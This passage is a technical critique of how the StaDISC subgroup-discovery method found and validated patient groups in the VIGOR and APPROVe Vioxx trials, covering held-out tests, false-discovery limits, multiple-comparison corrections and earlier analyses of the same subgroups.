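StaDISC also tested its method on 1,056 patients from an AIDS trial, comparing a combination of two drugs with one of the drugs alone. Overall, the share of patients who avoided AIDS, death or a large fall in immune cells was 13 percentage points higher with the combination. The tree split patients by their count of CD8 cells (a type of immune cell), body weight and earlier treatment. Among patients with high CD8 counts, those with less earlier treatment gained 22 to 23 points. Patients with low CD8 counts and low weight had no apparent benefit.

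Across 100 random divisions of the data, the distilled trees used CD8 count and weight more than 94% of the time. Ordinary causal trees, fitted directly to the outcomes, used none of the main clinical features in more than 82% of the divisions. All the divisions reused the same patients, so this shows that the method is consistent within one trial but doesn't show that the groups would recur in another. VIGOR would be a harder test because setting aside half of its patients would leave only about 30 CVT events for finding the groups and 30 for measuring their effects.

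### Limiting false discoveries

A doctor cannot tell from a stability score of 45% how likely a group is to be spurious, and StaDISC sets no limit on the number of false groups it may report. *Causal Stability Selection* (Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi, 2026) provides such a limit for the simpler task of finding individual features that change a treatment's effect. The method repeatedly draws a random subset of patients, predicts the treatment's effect on them with an estimator fitted to everyone else, and selects the features that best explain the predictions. It reports the features that are selected often enough.

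The expected number of false discoveries then has an upper limit. If each round selects about q of p features and there are many rounds, the limit is roughly:

> p × (q ÷ p)⁶ ÷ γ

Here γ is the cut-off, from 0 to 1, for reporting a feature. The limit holds only if, on average, the method selects an irrelevant feature repeatedly no more often than random selection would. This condition could fail if a chance pattern in the trial skews the estimates round after round.

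Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi show the need to limit false discoveries using simulated data on 1,000 patients and 100 features, ten of which changed the treatment effect. More than 80% of the features that lasso selected from predicted effects were false, but it found all ten with very few errors when given the true effects. The false discoveries therefore came mainly from errors in the predicted effects, and CellSearch must also rely on predicted effects. Across 34 other simulated settings, causal stability selection was the only method tested that consistently kept false discoveries at or below the target rate.

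The 80% figure does not apply to StaDISC. With 90 irrelevant features out of 100, random selection would be wrong 90% of the time, whereas StaDISC started with 16 features chosen for their medical relevance. Every simulation had at least 25 features. But the simulations also used continuous outcomes with fairly strong signals, and VIGOR's rare events make predicted effects noisier.

The guarantee is also weaker with few features. If each round selects eight features and γ is 0.5, the limit is far below 0.01 false discoveries with 100 features, but about 0.5 with 16. The guarantee would still be useful for VIGOR, but it would apply only to single features. It could support the claim that steroid use changes Vioxx's effect on GI events, but not that the change is largest in steroid users who are elderly or have hypertension.

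## Testing the groups on held-out patients and in a second trial

Dwivedi and colleagues used CellSearch to choose the six groups from predicted effects. They then measured each group's effect in the 20% of VIGOR patients they had held out and in APPROVe, the placebo-controlled trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx. Each t-statistic again compares a group's effect with the average effect, not with zero.

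### The held-out patients

Effects in this table are in percentage points. The last column is the group's average t-statistic over the 12 validation folds.

| Outcome | Group | Events, held-out | Effect, training | Effect, held-out (standard error) | t, held-out | t, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI | Earlier GI event | 8 of 129 | −5.7 | −5.5 (4.2) | −1.01 | −0.99 |
| GI | Steroids and hypertension | 6 of 238 | −5.0 | −3.7 (2.1) | −1.06 | −1.57 |
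| GI | Steroids and elderly | 9 of 227 | −5.1 | −6.3 (2.6) | −2.00 | −1.38 |
| GI | Any of the three | 19 of 471 | −3.8 | −4.7 (1.8) | −2.22 | −1.59 |
| CVT | Aspirin criteria | 5 of 58 | +6.2 | +10.3 (7.4) | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| CVT | Male and elderly | 0 of 111 | +4.0 | 0 (0) | −1.16 | 0.85 |
| CVT | Atherosclerotic disease | 6 of 78 | +4.4 | +4.7 (6.0) | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| CVT | Any of the three | 6 of 175 | +4.2 | +2.4 (2.8) | 0.77 | 1.55 |

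All three GI groups again had larger reductions than the average of 1.6 points. Only the elderly steroid users and the combined group had t-statistics below −1.96, the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 0.025 level. The other two were unlikely to reach it, because the held-out set is only as large as a validation fold. A group whose t-statistic averages −1.57 on sets of that size would fall below −1.96 only about a third of the time.

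The CVT results are weaker because only 12 held-out patients had an event. The figures for the aspirin group are consistent with four events on Vioxx and one on naproxen. If one of those four patients had been on naproxen instead, the effect would have fallen from 10.3 points to about 3.4. Everyone in the aspirin group also has atherosclerotic disease, and the elderly men had no events, so the held-out evidence for the CVT groups comes from events in six patients.

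Among elderly men, 12 of the 383 in the training data had a CVT event, but none of the 111 held out did. If chance alone had split those 12 events between the two sets, the held-out set would have received none about 5% of the time. Selection makes such a drop in the event rate more likely, because the estimators were fitted to the training patients' events, which favours groups that happened to have many.

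The team estimated Vioxx's effect on each group's other outcome using all 8,076 patients, since that outcome had not been used to find the group. Vioxx raised CVT risk by 0.8 points for steroid users with hypertension and by 1.5 points for elderly steroid users. Neither increase differs clearly from the average of 0.6 points (t = 0.44 and 1.42). For patients with an earlier GI event, CVT risk was 0.6 points lower on Vioxx (t = −2.66).

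Dwivedi and colleagues found no sign that Vioxx reduced GI events especially strongly in the aspirin and atherosclerotic groups, where it lowered the risk by 2.7 and 2.8 points (t = −0.71 and −0.96). The reduction was larger among elderly men, at 4.5 points (t = −1.85), and in the combined CVT group, at 4.0 points (t = −2.27). When the training and held-out patients were pooled, Vioxx led to about four fewer GI events and about four more CVT events per 100 people in the combined group. Both effects were larger than average, so choosing a drug for these patients meant weighing a larger GI benefit against a larger CVT risk.

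### How APPROVe differs from VIGOR

APPROVe tested whether Vioxx prevents colon polyps from coming back. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported its cardiovascular results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. APPROVe differed from VIGOR in almost every way that could change the size of an effect.

| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
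| Patients | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | 2,587 with recently removed colon polyps |
| Comparison | Naproxen | Placebo |
| Daily dose of Vioxx | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Length | Median follow-up of nine months | Three years of treatment planned; average on Vioxx 2.4 years |
| Men | 20% | 62% |
| Had used steroids | 56% | 3% |
| Low-dose aspirin | Not allowed | Allowed from May 2000 |

A trial's length affects the results because the effects are differences in risk accumulated over the whole trial. In APPROVe, Bresalier and colleagues counted 22 patients with confirmed thrombotic events on Vioxx and 20 on placebo in the first 18 months, then 24 and 6 in the next 18. A shorter trial would have found a much smaller difference. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), used a narrower set of events and longer follow-up, and found the data compatible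 with an early increase in risk.

Dwivedi and colleagues counted 57 CVT events on Vioxx and 32 on placebo, more than the 46 and 26 that Bresalier and colleagues reported during treatment and the 14 days after it. The extra events presumably come from follow-up after patients stopped treatment. According to the final analysis, extended cardiovascular follow-up reached only 84% of participants.

The researchers' APPROVe files did not label GI events or four of the features they needed: the aspirin criteria, atherosclerotic disease, hypertension and steroid use. They listed terms that identified these in VIGOR's medical and drug records, then searched APPROVe's records for the same terms. In VIGOR, the list for GI events found 166 of the 177 patients with a confirmed event and wrongly flagged 12 others. The lists for the aspirin criteria, atherosclerotic disease and hypertension missed only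 two patients in total. The steroid list found every user but also flagged 248 non-users.

In APPROVe, the search found 27 patients with GI events on Vioxx and 6 on placebo. In *Peptic Ulcer and Bleeding Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, Lanas, Baron and colleagues (2007) reported 0.88 confirmed events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.18 on placebo. Multiplying these rates by the patient-years in the 2005 report (3,059 and 3,327) gives 26.9 and 6.0 events, which match the search's counts. The totals could match even if some of the patients differ. Dwivedi and colleagues state that nobody adjudicated GI events in APPROVe, but Lanas and colleagues describe an external committee that adjudicated them without knowing which drug each patient took.

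The aspirin group is harder to reproduce in APPROVe because nobody in the VIGOR group was taking aspirin, whereas APPROVe allowed low doses. A search of medical histories can identify patients who met the criteria but not which of them took aspirin, so the APPROVe group may include people whom aspirin was already protecting.

### Results in APPROVe

| Outcome | Group | Events | Effect (standard error) | t |
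|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVT | Aspirin criteria | 13 of 151 | +10.7 (4.3) | 2.13 |
| CVT | Male and elderly | 30 of 416 | +6.9 (2.5) | 2.25 |
| CVT | Atherosclerotic disease | 17 of 250 | +6.8 (3.1) | 1.66 |
| CVT | Any of the three | 41 of 588 | +6.5 (2.1) | 2.65 |
| CVT | All patients | 89 of 2,587 | +2.0 (0.7) | – |
| GI | Earlier GI event | 6 of 184 | +6.6 (2.6) | 2.01 |
| GI | Steroids and hypertension | 0 of 30 | – | – |
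| GI | Steroids and elderly | 0 of 21 | – | – |
| GI | All patients | 33 of 2,587 | +1.6 (0.4) | – |

In all three CVT groups, Vioxx added more than three times the average risk. The result for elderly men is the most informative, because this group had failed in the held-out set and now had 30 events, more than it had in all of VIGOR.

APPROVe had too few steroid users to test two of the three GI groups. One of these, elderly steroid users, was the only individual group that was significant at the 0.025 level in the held-out set. The evidence for this group therefore comes only from VIGOR.

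Among patients with an earlier GI event, Vioxx lowered GI risk compared with naproxen in VIGOR but raised it compared with a placebo in APPROVe, because naproxen, unlike a placebo, damages the gut. All six of this group's GI events in APPROVe occurred in patients on Vioxx. Dwivedi and colleagues argue that the two trials agree, since the effect on these patients was larger than average in both. That is reasonable evidence that their guts are easily injured. But nobody in APPROVe was assigned naproxen, so the trial doesn't test whether these patients gain the most by taking Vioxx instead of naproxen, which is the claim a doctor would act on.

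### Correcting for five tests

The more groups a team tests, the more likely one is to pass by luck. Dwivedi and colleagues applied the Holm correction to their five APPROVe comparisons. It keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on up to 0.05 ÷ 1.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off. That comparison fails, and so do all those after it.

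| Comparison | t | One-sided p | Cut-off | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any CVT group | 2.650 | 0.0040 | 0.0100 | 0.0080 |
| Male and elderly, CVT | 2.251 | 0.0122 | 0.0125 | 0.0244 |
| Aspirin criteria, CVT | 2.128 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Earlier GI event, GI | 2.012 | 0.0221 | 0.0250 | 0.0442 |
| Atherosclerotic disease, CVT | 1.664 | 0.0481 | 0.0500 | 0.0961 |

The team reported that all five comparisons passed. For the third, the printed p-value equals the printed cut-off. The published group sizes and effect are consistent with 11 events among 81 patients on Vioxx and 2 among 70 on placebo, which gives a p-value of 0.01665, just under the cut-off of 0.01667. But the p-value relies on a normal approximation that is not accurate to five decimal places with only two events in one arm. With one fewer event on Vioxx, the p-value would have been about 0.03, and the procedure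 would have stopped there, with only the first two comparisons passing.

The choice of one-sided tests matters even more. With two-sided tests, the second comparison is no longer significant (p = 0.0244, against a threshold of 0.0125), which leaves the combined CVT group as the only significant result. Bombardier and colleagues used two-sided tests throughout the original VIGOR report.

One-sided tests are defensible for the CVT groups because StaDISC picked them in VIGOR, where Vioxx seemed to harm them more than average. If these groups had shown less harm than average in APPROVe, the team would have had to count that as a failure, not as a discovery in the other direction. The test therefore only needs to guard against mistaking a chance excess of harm for a real one.

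This argument doesn't cover patients with an earlier GI event, because VIGOR suggested a negative effect and the APPROVe test was for a positive one. Medical knowledge could have led someone to predict that Vioxx would injure these patients more than a placebo, but that prediction did not come from StaDISC. Testing this group two-sided and the others one-sided raises its p-value to 0.0442, which is still the fourth smallest but now above the cut-off of 0.025. It therefore fails, which means the atherosclerotic group fails too. The combined CVT group, the elderly men and the aspirin group still pass.

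The team did not correct the held-out results in VIGOR for multiple comparisons. If they had applied the same procedure to the four GI comparisons, none would be significant, even with one-sided tests. The smallest p-value, for the combined group, is 0.013, which is above its cut-off of 0.0125.

### The group with an earlier GI event

Dwivedi and colleagues single out patients with an earlier GI event as especially promising for further clinical work. This group had the highest stability score, a large reduction in GI risk and an apparent fall in CVT risk on Vioxx, the combination the team had hoped to find.

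The fall in CVT risk is based on two events among 630 patients, both on naproxen. The group would have had four or five events at the trial's average rate. The t-statistic of −2.66 overstates the evidence because, with no events on Vioxx, the formula treats the risk in that arm as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. If two events were drawn at random from the trial's 59, of which 18 were on naproxen, both would be naproxen events about 9% of the time. In APPROVe, Vioxx added 2.2 points of CVT risk for this group, against 2.0 for everyone, so there was no sign that these patients avoided the added risk. That estimate is also imprecise, with four events and a standard error of 2.2 points.

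The GI benefit is better supported, and it is larger in this group mostly because these patients started at higher risk. In VIGOR, 9.8% of them had a GI event on naproxen and about 4% on Vioxx, compared with 3.0% and 1.4% in the whole trial. Dwivedi and colleagues give the relative risk (the risk on Vioxx divided by the risk on naproxen) as 0.43 for the group and 0.46 for the whole trial, so Vioxx worked about as well for these patients as for everyone else. With a relative risk of 0.46, the group's reduction would have been 9.8 × (1 − 0.46) = 5.3 percentage points, nearly all of the 5.6 points observed.

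Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the right scale depends on the context, and they plan a version of StaDISC for relative risk. There is a good case for using the absolute scale in treatment decisions. Over the length of the trial, about 18 patients with an earlier GI event would have had to take Vioxx instead of naproxen to prevent one GI event, compared with about 62 patients overall. A doctor needs these numbers to weigh that benefit against a risk to the heart, and can't get them from a ratio of 0.43 alone.

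However, if the relative risk is the same for everyone, an analyst can find the patients who benefit most by predicting who will have a GI event on naproxen. This is easier than estimating treatment effects because the analyst can check each prediction against that patient's outcome.

The relative risk might be lower in the two steroid groups. Their event counts and effects in the whole of VIGOR imply values of roughly 0.2 for the group with hypertension and 0.3 for the elderly group, well below 0.46. Those figures include the training patients, so selection probably exaggerates the benefit. In the held-out set, the results are consistent with 4 events on Vioxx and 15 on naproxen across the three GI groups combined, and 7 on Vioxx and 9 on naproxen among everyone else. If the relative risk were the same inside and outside the groups, a split at least that favourable to the groups would still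 occur about 14% of the time.

### What earlier analyses had already found

The leading GI group was familiar before VIGOR began. The trial's designers stratified the randomization by whether patients had an earlier GI event, and Bombardier and colleagues reported relative risks for several groups in 2000:

| Group | Relative risk of a GI event | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier GI event | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
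| No earlier GI event | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Taking steroids at the start | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Not taking steroids at the start | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.2 |

They found no significant difference within either pair. Even in a group at very low risk (under 65, no earlier event, no steroids and no *Helicobacter pylori*), the relative risk was 0.1, but the interval ran from 0.02 to 1.0. Laine and colleagues later reanalysed VIGOR by risk factor and had confirmed by 2003 that Vioxx kept its advantage over naproxen in high-risk patients. Doctors already knew that such painkillers were more dangerous for older people because their baseline risk was higher.

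The earlier report had covered steroid use by itself but not in combination with age or hypertension, so these combinations are StaDISC's main contribution on GI events. The evidence for the combination with hypertension is weaker, since its held-out t-statistic was only −1.06 and it could not be tested in APPROVe.

The aspirin group was not new either. Bombardier and colleagues had pointed out its large share of the heart attacks, although Curfman and colleagues later questioned the accuracy of that report's data. In APPROVe, Bresalier and colleagues had found a relative risk of 9.59 (interval 1.36 to 416) among patients with symptomatic atherosclerotic disease, against 1.58 among the rest. The difference between the two relative risks was not significant (P = 0.096). Kevin Horgan, a member of the StaDISC team, was a co-author of that report and worked for Merck at the time, so the team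 may have known of this pattern before testing the atherosclerotic disease group in APPROVe, even though the group came from VIGOR.

The 2005 report also found a high relative risk among people with diabetes (6.10, compared with 1.55 for those without). StaDISC could not have found this group because diabetes was not among the ten features the team kept for CVT events.

Elderly men are the most novel of the CVT groups. Bresalier and colleagues had tested age and sex separately and found no significant difference in relative risk for either, but they did not report the two together. In the APPROVe data that Dwivedi and colleagues used, the figures for elderly men imply that about 11% had a CVT event on Vioxx and 4% on placebo. Their relative risk was therefore nearly 3, compared with 1.8 for the whole trial, so a higher baseline risk alone would not explain their added harm.
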